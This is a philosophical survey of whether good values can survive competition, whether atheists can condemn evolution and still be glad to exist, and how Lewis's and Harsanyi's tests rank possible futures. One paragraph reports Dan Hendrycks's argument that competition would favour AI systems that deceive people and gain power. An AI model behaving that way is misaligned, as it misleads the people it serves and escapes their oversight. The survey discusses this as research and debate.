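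Hanson could reply that the uploads who multiplied would be the ones who valued life even when it was hard, so they would consider their lives worth living. They might be right, because selection could produce uploads who love their work. But selection would also favour uploads who kept working and making copies because they feared deletion, so an upload's willingness to carry on would be weak evidence that its life was going well.

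His defence also applies only where somebody is left to enjoy life, so it doesn't help with the outsourcing scenario. In a world of conscious workers, he and Bostrom could agree about how each worker felt and still disagree about how good the result was. A trillion lives barely worth living might contain more total happiness than a few billion excellent ones, but philosophers disagree about whether that would make the more crowded world better.

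## Since 2014: whether good values can survive competition

Bostrom feared that agents who care about play, art and friendship would eventually lose to agents who do not. Several later writers have asked whether this would happen, and many of them start from *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander (2014). Moloch was an ancient god to whom people sacrificed children. Alexander uses the name for what he calls multipolar traps, in which competitors striving for one thing can get ahead by giving up something else they value. Once some do so, the rest have to follow, and everyone loses what they gave up without gaining on anyone else.

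One of his examples is a lake shared by fish farms. Suppose there are 100 farms, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm, including itself, $10 a month, and a filter that stops the waste costs $300 a month. If all the farmers run filters, each earns $700, and if none do, each earns nothing. But a farmer who switches off a filter saves $300 and loses only $10, whatever the others do.

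A reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, finds this outlook too pessimistic and suggests treating people as 95 per cent selfish instead of 100. On a simple reading, that would not save the lake. Switching off one filter costs the other 99 farms $990. A farmer who gave their losses a twentieth of the weight of his own would count this as $49.50, so he would still switch off his filter. He would keep it running only if he gave their losses nearly 30 per cent of the weight of his own. But a little goodwill may still help, because people who would not give up $300 a month for their neighbours might spend an hour a month checking filters, and fines could then keep the filters running.

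### Races that everyone would like to stop

All the fish farmers prefer the clean lake. In *Can Goodness Compete?*, a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such cases negative-sum dynamics. Countries in an arms race would rather keep smaller arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere, and settlers racing across space would rather not burn most of the resources they find. These problems are easier than they look because nobody wants the outcome, so the competitors can in principle agree to stop.

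He complains that Alexander's essay does not properly separate this from a harder problem, which is that some agents may lose because of what they value, even if nobody wastes anything. An agreement cannot save those agents if the winners like the outcome.

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how the fishers of Alanya in Turkey solved the easier problem in the 1970s without any outside authority. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered places, drew lots for them, moved along one place each day and policed the system themselves. Even this problem can be difficult in practice, though, and rival states face two further obstacles. First, they may be unable to reveal how strong they are without becoming weaker. For example, a country may want to prove that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack, but showing where they are would make them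 easier to destroy. Second, states may break their promises. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and divide the disputed land in that proportion to avoid fighting. The land makes the first country stronger, so it can now demand more.

Future technology might help states keep treaties. They could put large sums in escrow and forfeit them if they cheated, or jointly build robots to enforce the terms. But Assadi warns that deception may improve as well. In a 2015 contest, programmers tried to hide a way to cheat in innocent-looking software for checking whether an object was a nuclear weapon. The winning program could pass an object as a weapon even if it contained only a very small amount of fissile material.

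### Copying a rival's strategy

The hopeful answer to the harder problem is the strategy-stealing assumption, which Carlsmith takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Under this assumption, agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their rivals do to gain power. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happiness can gather resources the same way as a machine that wants to fill it with paper clips, and the two differ only in how they eventually use those resources.

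Good values could survive competition without people doing the work themselves. Carlsmith thinks that once machines are advanced enough, they will outcompete humans at almost every job. But parents who can't fight can still hire a security guard to protect their children, and the parents' values then direct the guard's work. In the same way, good values might direct very capable machines, provided people can give machines good goals as easily and cheaply as bad ones.

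Christiano argued in 2013 that selection favours patience, not selfishness, in a passage Tomasik (2013) quotes at length in *The Future of Darwinism*. In his account, kind people have tended to spend what they have on helping others soon, while ambitious people have spent it on gaining more power, so the ambitious have ended up in charge. An altruist who cared about the distant future would gain power first and help later. Tomasik finds it plausible that some altruism would survive this way, but he expects it to remain a minority value because selfish people can be patient too. A rich egoist who hopes to live for billions of years, for example, has as much reason to plan ahead as an altruist.

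Carl Shulman applied the same reasoning to space in 2012, in what Assadi believes was the first argument of this kind. If two civilisations begin to settle an empty universe at the same time, one wanting to create happy lives and the other wanting only to expand, the first can expand just as fast by postponing the happy lives until almost nothing is left to claim. Its probes need to carry only one extra instruction, about what to do at the end. They already have to carry an enormous amount of data and machinery, so the instruction might slow them by one part in a trillion, which would leave them a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years.

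In an infinite universe, even this tiny disadvantage would eventually matter. Suppose the two civilisations start ten light-years apart and their probes can fly past stars that the other has settled. In the direction away from its rival, the slower civilisation has a lead of ten light-years. A rival that was faster by a trillionth would catch up only after ten trillion light-years, but because the universe is expanding, probes could reach only galaxies within some billions of light-years. A rival that was 1 per cent faster would catch up after 1,000 light-years, well within our own galaxy. The hopeful conclusion therefore holds only if the disadvantage is extremely small.

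### Values that lose because of their content

Carlsmith suggests that an agent with locust-like values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, might have the larger advantage. It might burn a whole galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster to the next. People who wanted to fill the galaxy with happy lives would not do this, and neither would the paper-clip machine, because both need the galaxy afterwards.

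Good agents could copy the locusts for a while. Shulman expected them to burn resources for speed whenever they would gain more than they burned, and to stop as unclaimed stars became scarce. They might keep pace this way, but only by destroying much of what they were competing for. They also could not negotiate a truce, because the locusts would not want to burn less.

Nobody has ever met such an agent, and Carlsmith admits that it is slightly unfair to pick the one value system that nobody could bargain with. An audience member pointed out that agents with bad values may have handicaps of their own. Still, competition might push people some way towards being locusts. A person who first wants money in order to buy things may come to want it for its own sake, and then be better at getting it. (By the end of the talk, Carlsmith regretted the word "locust" because it made these beings sound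 like pests, and wondered whether "power maximizer" would be better.)

His other exceptions are more familiar. An agent that refuses to lie, steal or kill has fewer strategies than one that will do anything. If the most effective strategy involves suffering or tyranny, an agent that cares about the victims loses something by using it, while a callous rival does not. An agent that has to protect frail human beings has more to defend than one that protects only itself.

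Scruples can also be an advantage. A trader who never cheats may find more partners than one who cheats whenever cheating is profitable. Liberal countries have done well over the past century, perhaps partly for this reason, but Carlsmith thinks a hundred years is too short to show which political systems compete best.

Some agents may also not care whether their successors share their values. Suppose two founders and all their descendants could each make ten copies, but one lineage uses half its resources to check the copies and so makes only five. By the third generation of copies, the careless lineage has 1,000 new members and the careful one has 125. Shulman, like Bostrom, thought that digital minds could easily prevent copying errors, but this would not stop descendants from changing their values as they learned.

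### Whether space would favour defenders

The danger from locusts also depends on how easily they could take territory that others have already settled. If attack is easier than defence, good agents will have to keep building weapons, and locusts would readily join that arms race.

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought that space would favour defenders with a probability of perhaps 80 per cent, and that leaving locusts unchecked would therefore lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. This follows if good agents lose everything when attack has the advantage and nothing when defence does:

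expected loss = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

But strong defences protect only what somebody already holds, and they protect locusts too. If locusts were the first to reach a quarter of the galaxies, they could keep them, and the expected loss would be

0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4

The commenter still wanted serious precautions if defence proved weak, or while its strength was uncertain. Carlsmith is surprised by how often people tell him they are confident that space warfare favours defence. Another worry in the comments is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy everything it reached. If a small group anywhere could set it off, guarding one's own galaxy would not protect it.

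Assadi also considers the question open. Distance has protected people before. Farmers could not take over the most remote islands until they had ships that could reach them, so hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies too far apart for anything to travel between them. But good agents would have to survive until then, and might have to give up a great deal in the meantime.

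### A future that almost nobody chose

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, whether or not the result is bad.

The example is the spread of agriculture. Farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers came to outnumber hunter-gatherers and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. But early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake because nobody chose it for humanity.

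Modern countries seem freer to choose. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, even though this probably makes them less competitive. Assadi suggests that such freedom may depend on rapid technological change. The institutions that work best with one technology don't have time to spread everywhere before a new technology arrives and different institutions work best. If technology eventually stops advancing, selection will have much more time to act.

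Three things might prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are harmful but give an advantage. Strong coordination between independent states could do the same. Or defence might be so much easier than attack that each society could ignore its competitors. Assadi finds it hard to see how anything else would work, and gives a formula for people who think nothing else would:

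P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who puts each of the three factors at 60 per cent gets 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. A 10 per cent chance that humanity dies out first would lower this to about 19 per cent. For three equal factors to give less than 1 per cent, each barrier would need a nearly 80 per cent chance of appearing if the earlier ones did not. Assadi offers no estimate, but argues that dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence.

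The formula assumes that without these barriers, competition is certain to lead somewhere almost nobody would have chosen. Someone who gives a one in four chance that it would lead somewhere people wanted anyway should reduce the 22 per cent to about 16. But the barriers may also fail after they appear. Assadi notes that even a world government that lasted a million years would rule for only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth will still support life.

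### What competition might leave

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution. They vary, developers build new ones from old ones, and some spread more than others. Hendrycks expected competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that replace human workers, deceive people and gain power. Developers choose which systems to copy, as breeders choose which dogs to breed. They could therefore select for honesty instead, if they can afford to lose business to less careful rivals.

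Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, is more hopeful about a world of many competing AI systems. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single type has replaced all the others. When one type becomes common, others do well by specialising against it, which limits its spread. Competition also helped to produce human friendship, kindness and anger at cheats, because people who worked together could defeat those who did not.

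A standard game shows when working together pays. Two players each score 3 in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat scores 5 and the other scores nothing. Suppose that a player who has been a victim of cheating never cooperates again, and that the chance of another round is always p. Then, on average,

cooperating throughout scores 3 / (1 − p)

cheating from the start scores 5 + p / (1 − p)

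Cooperation scores higher when p is greater than one half. Millidge lists several conditions that favour it, including good memories, good communication and roughly equal power. Future AI systems might remember everything and read one another's thoughts, which would make cheating difficult, but they might also differ enormously in power.

This cooperation would not extend to the powerless. If the victim cannot retaliate or leave, the cheat can score 5 in every round, however long the game lasts. Tomasik therefore expects powerful agents to keep cooperating with one another, but is unsure whether compassion for animals and other powerless beings will last. One commenter on Millidge's talk made a similar point about how people have treated other species.

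Another commenter distinguished cooperation from friendship. A friend cares about the other person for their own sake, but someone who cooperates only because it benefits them will betray a partner once it no longer does. A third pointed out that corporations can have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead. A reply accepted that competition does not systematically produce goodness, but maintained that it can and that it sometimes did in human evolution.

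Whether such a world would be dead depends on whether anything in it is conscious. Carlsmith leaves open the possibility that any intelligent mind with a model of itself is conscious. If so, a universe full of locusts would be full of conscious beings, because the locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships. He is less hopeful about pleasure, and he doubts that beauty simply follows from efficient design, since missiles are not very beautiful. He also rejects the view that goodness and power are the same thing, and finds its most extreme form in Teilhard.

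If the locusts were conscious, it would matter how their lives went, but they could still be miserable. Carlsmith compares a future like this to nature today, which some people think is bad and others think is a mix of good and bad.

A comment on *Moloch and the Pareto Optimal Frontier* suggests that good values and competitive success may improve together at first and come into conflict only near the limits of technology. A vaccine, for example, makes workers healthier and more productive. Once no such improvements remain, an employer may be able to increase output only by taking away something workers value.

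### Too little control and too much

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least to keep locust-like values from gaining power. Alexander hoped for a "Gardener", a being that would shape the world to suit human values, much as T. H. Huxley's gardener shaped a plot of land. Alexander doubted that an authoritarian society could protect its values by itself, because it would probably lose to foreign civilisations without such limits.

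The control could easily become frightening. A government might have to restrict reproduction, research, weapons and space travel. Carlsmith compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a world dictatorship could stay in power by preventing all change. This is simpler than preventing only the changes that threaten it, and without competitors the dictatorship would not fall behind.

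Suppose that an ideal future is worth 1, an empty one 0 and a permanent tyranny −1. If uncontrolled competition loses 20 per cent of the ideal, as the commenter estimated, its expected value is 0.8. A world government that prevented the loss, but had a probability p of becoming a permanent tyranny, would have an expected value of

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

It would be the better choice only if p were below 10 per cent. If competition lost 40 per cent, p could be as high as 20 per cent. Nobody knows these numbers well, but a serious danger from competition is not enough to justify every remedy. Assadi thinks that coordination between states may be more promising than a world government. He also points out that if competition shapes history more than people's decisions do, we have less reason to think our decisions can prevent an evolutionary future.

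Hanson doubts that present values deserve so much protection. In 2026 he argued that the strongest selection has usually come from things people call evil, such as war, political scheming and ruthless business. He thinks modern norms now change quickly, with too little selection to keep them adaptive, and that a world government should not try to preserve them. If we want to keep something precious, such as open inquiry, he recommends making it part of a way of life that competes successfully. This is good advice for anything that helps a society compete. But it does not help people or animals who are too weak to be useful, and a norm that protects them could be good even if it makes a society less competitive.

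Ending competition would not necessarily end suffering. Tomasik points out that a unified civilisation might run simulations of evolution that contained suffering animals, or create minds that learned through pain. He would still be more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition.

A member of Carlsmith's audience proposed a more limited rule, under which people could have any values they liked as long as nobody created locusts. Carlsmith agreed that this would leave most people free to live as they pleased if only a narrow range of values were dangerous, though he would also want to exclude sadists. But somebody would still need the power to find and stop anyone creating locusts anywhere in settled space, and could use the same power against everyone else.

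## Since 2018: whether one can condemn evolution and be glad to exist

Everyone who would like to restrain natural selection owes their existence to it. In a 1995 interview, the biologist Richard Dawkins called natural selection "a very unpleasant process" and said he didn't want to live in that kind of world and wanted to change it so that natural selection no longer applied. In a 2010 lecture, he said that we have cause to "give thanks for our highly improbable existence" and for the evolutionary processes that led to it, though we do not owe the thanks to anyone.

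The philosopher Yujin Nagasawa, in *The Problem of Evil for Atheists* (2018), argues that many atheists are committed to a bleak view of evolution and a grateful view of life, and that these views conflict.

### Systemic evil and existential optimism

People who argue from evil against God's existence usually point to particular events, such as the Holocaust, or to kinds of event, such as earthquakes. Nagasawa thinks natural selection raises a deeper difficulty, which he calls systemic evil, the badness of a natural order that depends on suffering, beyond the badness of each instance. He compares nature to a small cage in which animals fight over food until only a few are left. Even if someone could explain why God allowed each fight, we could still ask why there was a cage.

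Existential optimism is his name for the view that the world is good overall and that we should be grateful to exist in it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We exist only because of a biological system that guarantees suffering for countless sentient animals.
2. A world with such a system at its base does not seem good overall, and gratitude for existing in it seems out of place.
3. Most atheists, like most theists, are existential optimists.
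4. So both have to give up their optimism or find something that makes up for the suffering.
5. Atheists usually believe that the material universe is all there is, so they have to find it there. Theists can also look to God and an afterlife.

Nagasawa compares optimists who know about evolution to people who smile while standing on the corpses of those who died so that they could live. He adds that theists can use any reply atheists give, because theists believe in the material universe too. Theists therefore seem to be at least as well placed as atheists.

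### The apology paradox

In 2000, the philosopher Janna Thompson described a similar conflict, which she called the apology paradox. Suppose your grandparents would never have met without the Holocaust. You are glad to be alive, but you also think the Holocaust should never have happened. Thompson's solution is that you can regret owing your existence to such a crime. You would prefer a world in which you existed without it, and this preference is coherent even if that world would be very unlike ours.

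Nagasawa denies that this solution works for natural selection. He grants that we could exist without it in some possible world, but says that world would need different laws of nature. There, we might be silicon beings built by a higher intelligence, or immaterial spirits. He thinks that anyone who wishes for such a world instead of this one does not really consider this one good and is not happy to live in it.

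This last step is doubtful, because people can prefer something better without thinking that what they have is bad. A woman can think Japan is a good place to live, and be happy there, while wishing that it had no earthquakes. Her wish would require a very different geology, but it does not mean that she dislikes Japan.

Guy Kahane points out in *Optimism without theism?* (2021) that the comparison also obscures the distinction between whether the world is good overall and whether we owe our existence to past suffering. If extraterrestrials had created human beings separately, we would not owe our existence to the suffering of earlier animals, but that suffering would be just as bad. And even if the world were wonderful overall, it might still trouble us that we exist because of past suffering.

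### Whether a terrible past makes a bad world

Kahane divides existential optimism into a claim about value, that the world is good overall, and a claim about attitudes, that we should be grateful to exist in it. Atheism implies neither claim. The atheists Nagasawa quotes say they are grateful to be alive, but they don't say that the world contains more good than bad. Even if an atheist did believe this and found that it conflicted with the facts about evolution, they should give up the optimism, not the atheism. Kahane compares someone who gives up the atheism instead to a student who fails an exam and concludes that the teacher must be conspiring against her.

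Kahane also denies that a terrible past shows the world to be bad overall. Nagasawa had pictured the world as a painting in which good things are yellow and bad things grey, with a large area of grey beneath the yellow surface. Kahane objects that area is a poor measure of value. If billions of people lived in bliss in one small place and a handful were in mild pain across the rest of the universe, most of the painting would be grey, although the world would contain far more good than bad. What matters is the total, which depends on the disputed balance of happiness and suffering among animals, on how much human lives add, on a future nobody can foresee, and on any life that may exist beyond Earth. He concludes that we are in no position even to guess whether a world without God is good overall.

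He also doesn't think that systemic evil adds much to this total. Cancer is terrible because of the suffering and loss it causes, and the same suffering would be as bad if it had another cause. Suppose a natural order produces 100 units of suffering, and its being a system makes the world worse by another 150. A world in which accidents caused 200 units of suffering would then be better, though its inhabitants suffered twice as much. This seems wrong, so the badness of the system can't be greater than that of the suffering itself. But systemic causes matter in another way, because they give us reason to expect more suffering. Selection among animals that can suffer, unlike a single famine, will go on producing suffering until the conditions change.

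Kahane thinks that even if the world were bad overall, people could still be glad to exist, as long as their gladness was conditional. They could be glad that, given how badly things have gone, they are at least here and doing reasonably well. He also agrees with Nagasawa on a point that he thinks atheists tend to overlook. It would be odd to be outraged that a good God might allow so much suffering, and then forget about the suffering after deciding that there is no God.

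### Nagasawa's more modest optimism

In a 2024 book with the same title as his chapter, Nagasawa replaced existential optimism with modest optimism, the weaker view that the environment in which we exist is, overall and fundamentally, not bad. He defines this environment as the Earth's natural history in the past, present and foreseeable future, so an optimist can no longer appeal to happy civilisations in other galaxies or to a glorious distant future. Kahane had already objected to a similar restriction that Nagasawa suggested to him privately. Kahane argued that if only the part of the world relevant to us counts, many people would say that this part is the present or recent human history, which would make the evolutionary past irrelevant too.

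The philosopher Graham Oppy reviewed the book and proposed a still weaker optimism, that our environment is "not too bad". He expects no more than this, so he is not disappointed by what he finds. Nagasawa, in his *Response to Graham Oppy’s Review of The Problem of Evil for Atheists* (2025), answers that the world does appear to be too bad, and that if it isn't, theists have no problem either. For the problem to apply to theists but not to him, Oppy would have to show that the world is bad enough to count against God but not against his optimism.

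That is easier than Nagasawa suggests, because theists and atheists expect different things of the world. If a friend who is learning to cook burns one dish out of five, the dinner is not too bad, but it is clearly not the work of a perfect cook. Nagasawa himself writes in the same reply that people who believe in an omnipotent and wholly good God should have high expectations of the world. Oppy's expectations are much lower, so the world could meet them and still fall short of what a theist should expect.

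Oppy also denies that natural selection has to involve suffering. It has operated for more than three billion years, but sentience is unlikely to have appeared before about 600 million years ago, so selection probably caused no suffering for at least four-fifths of that time. Nagasawa accepts this and claims instead that selection makes suffering inevitable once the relevant conditions are in place, including animals that can feel. Oppy is right that natural selection does not by definition involve suffering, as Spiegelman's RNA molecules also show, but Nagasawa's restated claim is enough for an argument about the history of the Earth. It leaves open whether selection among sentient animals could cause much less suffering under other conditions.

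Finally, Oppy remarks that a draw on this problem would not be a draw overall, since theists face other problems of evil that atheists do not. Nagasawa replies that he is not trying to show that theism is more plausible overall. This is more cautious than his 2018 chapter, where he concluded that the problem provides "a reason to give up atheism and a motivation to adopt theism".

### Being glad only of one's own life

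Another way to avoid the conflict is to adopt a more limited optimism. In *Selfish Comparative Optimism*, published in the St Andrews journal *Aporia*, Wilson Sugeng (2025) suggests that atheists can value their own lives without judging the world as a whole, just as people with a painful chronic illness may be grateful for some parts of their lives and not others. They can also say that existence is better than non-existence without saying that it is good.

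According to Sugeng, Nagasawa answers in his book that this changes the subject, and that people who choose to have children implicitly believe they are bringing them into a good world. Sugeng replies that parents may just be selfish. But even unselfish parents need not believe the world is good, since a mother may reasonably expect her child to have a good life without believing that most mice have good lives.

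The comparison with non-existence can show that a single life is worth having, but not that the world is better than one with nobody in it. Suppose one person's life is worth 10 units and all other lives together add up to −100. That person is better off than if they had never existed, but the world's total is −90, which is worse than the zero of a world with nobody in it. Sugeng avoids this result by assuming that existence is a good greater than any kind of non-existence, which a pessimist would deny.

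### Holiness instead of happiness

A more radical reply rejects the assumption that suffering counts against the goodness of the world. In *The painful holiness of the real*, Eric Steinhart (2025) argues that a good ultimate reality need not aim at happiness. It may be holy, meaning that it creates as much intrinsic value as possible. Things have more of this value when they are more complex, diverse, beautiful or excellent in their functions. Evolution has produced a great deal of it, so on this view Nagasawa's painting is yellow throughout, and the world is good beneath the surface too.

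Steinhart holds that when a hawk kills a rabbit, both animals serve the good, the hawk by continuing its species and the rabbit by struggling. He regards the rabbit's pain as protective, and as neither good nor evil. He points out that people who cannot feel pain usually die young, because they don't notice their injuries.

Protective pain can still be bad for the animal that feels it, and once the hawk has a firm grip on the rabbit, the pain may no longer protect the rabbit at all. Steinhart also says that the value of a universe is proportional to the value of its most valuable parts. If so, the universe would be just as valuable whether all the less complex creatures were happy or in agony, provided that the most complex ones stayed the same. This makes his view consistent with optimism, but not with the kind of optimism that evolution threatened. Like Rolston's defence of predation, it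 offers no reassurance about how well the rabbits' lives go.

Many atheists would also reject the idea of a holy power that drives nature towards complexity. Steinhart infers this power from the fact that the laws of physics allow complex things to evolve, and he admits that an atheist who accepts the inference has become a kind of pantheist.

### When past suffering might be a necessary evil

In *Was Evolution Worth It?* (2022), Kahane returned to the question of how we should regard the suffering on which our existence depends. He argues that this suffering was worth it only if the world contains more good than bad overall and the good could not realistically have come about without the bad. He takes the first condition from Derek Parfit and the second from the philosopher Bernard Williams's discussion of Nietzsche. The first condition is not enough on its own. The world may have contained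 more good than bad in 1944, but we still look back on that year with horror because what happened did not have to happen.

Regret, on this account, compares what happened with what could realistically have happened instead. People who reach the platform just as their train leaves regret missing it because they could so easily have caught it. Kahane argues that the evolutionary past had no realistic alternative that was free of suffering but still contained something good. He makes these assumptions:

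- Nothing supernatural exists, so no god could have created happy animals directly.
- Nothing has value unless some beings can feel.
- Beings that can feel arise only through evolution, which always involves suffering on a huge scale.
- There is still a decent chance that the world will turn out good overall.

If all four are true, the realistic alternatives are other histories full of suffering or a universe in which nothing matters.

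History could still have been somewhat gentler, but it is hard to say which animals would have benefited. If a drought had never struck a herd of gazelles, the survivors would have mated at different times and with different partners, and before long the herd would have consisted of different animals. Rain would have helped the gazelles alive at the time, but the later ones that actually lived would never have existed. If most of those lives were bad, it would have been best for the animals if sentient life had never begun.

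Evolution might also have taken a path that led to a cleverer and kinder species than ours. Kahane doubts that we have to wish it had, any more than we have to regret that our parents did not have better children. He concedes that it would be hard to prefer the actual past if we were confident that another path would have involved far less suffering. Since we are not confident of that, he thinks we can provisionally regard past suffering as a necessary evil, which means neither welcoming it nor regretting it overall.

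He is uneasy about this conclusion. He asks whether we would accept a thousand-year Reich that murdered billions of people if a glorious future depended on it, and admits that he struggles with the question. He thinks it helps a little that most of the animals had very short lives, so each suffered for only a limited time.

The assumption about the final balance is also weaker than it needs to be. Kahane thinks it likely that the world was deep in deficit when humans first appeared, and doubtful that they have made up for it. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that history will end with a total of +200 and a 70 per cent chance that it will end with −100. The expected total is

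0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × (−100) = −10

On these figures, even with a 30 per cent chance of a good outcome, we should expect the suffering not to have been worth it. His case holds only if the good outcome is likely enough, or good enough, to outweigh the bad one.

Theists can't borrow every reply atheists have. The argument depends on how few alternatives nature offered, but as Kahane notes, every possibility would be realistic for a perfect supernatural being. Some theists argue that even God could produce creatures with selves of their own only through natural selection, but a claim about what is possible for an omnipotent being is much harder to defend than one about what was possible in nature.

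### Valuing the result, thanking the cause and wanting more

Dawkins's two remarks are easier to reconcile if we separate valuing the product of a process, being grateful for the process, and wanting the process to continue. A woman who receives a murder victim's heart can value the life it gives her without being grateful for the murder. A man cured by chemotherapy may be very grateful for it without wanting it to continue. Similarly, Dawkins can consistently value what evolution has produced, be grateful for the process and hope that it stops.

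The thanks are the most questionable part. Chemotherapy hurts the person it benefits, whereas most of the animals that suffered during our evolution got nothing in return. In this respect we are more like the woman with the transplanted heart, though the animals were not murdered, since nobody intended their deaths. We can be glad to be alive, and even grateful to the people who brought us up, without being grateful for what happened to the animals.

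Even if Kahane is right that evolution was the only realistic way to get from a lifeless planet to creatures that can feel and plan, this gives us no reason to want it to continue as before. Such creatures now exist, and they can do things that selection could not, such as treating a disease because it hurts. Anyone who wants selection to continue unchecked has to compare the lives it would produce with the lives people could bring about by restraining it.

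## 1946 to 2026: tests of whether a future is good to live in

To compare the lives in two possible futures, we need some way to weigh one creature's life against another's. In two thought experiments that do this, the judge imagines living in each future. In one, the judge lives every life there, one after another. In the other, the judge lives a single life, with an equal chance of getting any of them.

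### Living every life in turn

Later writers trace the idea of living every life to the American philosopher C. I. Lewis. On this approach, someone choosing for a group should weigh all the members' experiences as if one person were going to have them. These writers cite Lewis's *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). The last third of the book presents his theory of value, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis*.

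The philosopher William MacAskill opened *What We Owe the Future* (2022) with a version of this test, in which you imagine living every human life in order of birth. According to Prospect, you would have lived for around four trillion years by 2022. If humanity lasts as long as the average mammal species, 99.5 per cent of your life could still be ahead of you, for a total of about 800 trillion years. *Aggregative Principles of Social Justice* uses pollution to show how expecting to live other people's lives might change a decision. A government may care little about people its waste will poison in several thousand years, but a judge who expects to live those people's lives will care a great deal.

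If the judge adds up the good and bad in each life, the best world is the one with the largest total. But people don't always judge their own lives this way. Many would prefer a life that starts badly and improves to one that starts well and declines, even if both contain the same amount of happiness. A judge with that preference would care about the order of the lives, although a medieval farmer's life is the same for him whether the judge lives it before or after a modern dentist's.

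A more serious objection is that nobody lives all the lives. A woman who has a tooth out to avoid worse pain next year gets something back for her suffering, but she gets nothing back if she suffers so that a stranger can benefit. *separateness of persons* quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick, who wrote that a person used in this way "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". Utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total welfare, can reply that everyone else in need also has only one life. This is a good reply when somebody will lose whatever we do, but it doesn't compensate the person who loses. Imagining one judge who lives both lives makes this easy to forget.

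### An equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi replaced the long sequence of lives with a lottery. He introduced it in 1953, in his first publication, and returned to it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

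1. One outcome is better than another if a rational and sympathetic observer would prefer it when he had an equal chance of taking anyone's place.
2. To take Ann's place is to have her tastes and other traits, so the observer wants for himself as Ann whatever is good for Ann.
3. A rational observer values a lottery by its expected utility, which is the utility of each result multiplied by its probability, all added together.
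4. With n people, each place has a probability of 1/n, so the value of the outcome is (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n, the average utility.

The utilities come from choices between gambles. Suppose Ann likes bananas best and coconuts least, and we give these the values 1 and 0. If she is indifferent between getting an apple and taking a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a banana and a 40 per cent chance of a coconut, an apple is worth 0.6 to her. If a strawberry is worth 0.8 to Bob on a similar scale, then giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7 to the observer.

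A passage in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* shows that Harsanyi thought he needed no further ethical premise to reach average utilitarianism. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the utility numbers may not measure welfare. Suppose two people can have 5 units of welfare each, or one can have 10 and the other none. If utility equals welfare, the observer is indifferent, because both divisions average 5. If utility is the square root of welfare, he prefers the equal division, because its average utility is about 2.24, compared with about 1.58 for the unequal one.

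Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that Harsanyi needs another assumption to reach utilitarianism. But they think that even without it, he established an important link between the right attitude to risk in one's own life and the right attitude to inequality between people. An observer who would refuse a double-or-nothing bet on his own welfare should also give extra weight to people who are badly off.

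John Rawls also asked people to choose without knowing who they would be, but he did not let them assume they had an equal chance of being anyone. He thought they should choose principles that protected whoever ended up worst off.

### A billion beings or a trillion

Suppose that we must choose between two worlds and that a life at zero is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it.

| | World A | World B |
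|---|---|---|
| Beings | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| Welfare | everyone at +8 | a tenth at +20, the rest at −2 |
| Average welfare | 8 | 0.2 |
| Total welfare | 8 billion | 200 billion |
| Lives below zero | none | 900 billion |

A judge who lived every life and added up their value would choose B, which has 25 times the total. If each life lasted 80 years, he would spend 8 trillion years in excellent lives and 72 trillion in lives slightly worse than nothing. A judge with an equal chance of being anyone would choose A, where the average value is 40 times as high. Rawls's chooser would presumably pick A too, because its worst-off inhabitants are at +8.

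When two worlds have the same population, the one with the larger total also has the larger average, so Lewis's judge and Harsanyi's would agree. They disagree about A and B because the populations differ. Harsanyi's observer is certain of a place in either world, so the number of places doesn't matter.

We could change the lottery so that the observer might not exist. Suppose there are a trillion possible beings, and only one in a thousand of them would exist in A. If we count non-existence as zero, a ticket in A is worth 8 / 1,000 = 0.008 and a ticket in B is worth 0.2, which is again 25 times as much. But this lottery treats never existing as a loss to the person who never exists, and many philosophers deny that there is any such person.

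Ranking worlds by average or by total wellbeing can give awkward results. If a billion more people at +6 joined World A, the average would fall to 7, even though the newcomers would have good lives and nobody else would be affected. If we use totals instead, a trillion lives at +0.1, which are barely worth living, add up to 100 billion and rank far above World A.

World B's lead also depends on giving suffering the same weight as happiness. Its good lives add up to 2,000 billion and its bad ones to −1,800 billion. If a unit of suffering counted for 11 per cent more than a unit of happiness, B's total would fall to 2 billion, less than A's. At 12 per cent more, it would be −16 billion, and having no world at all would be better than having B.

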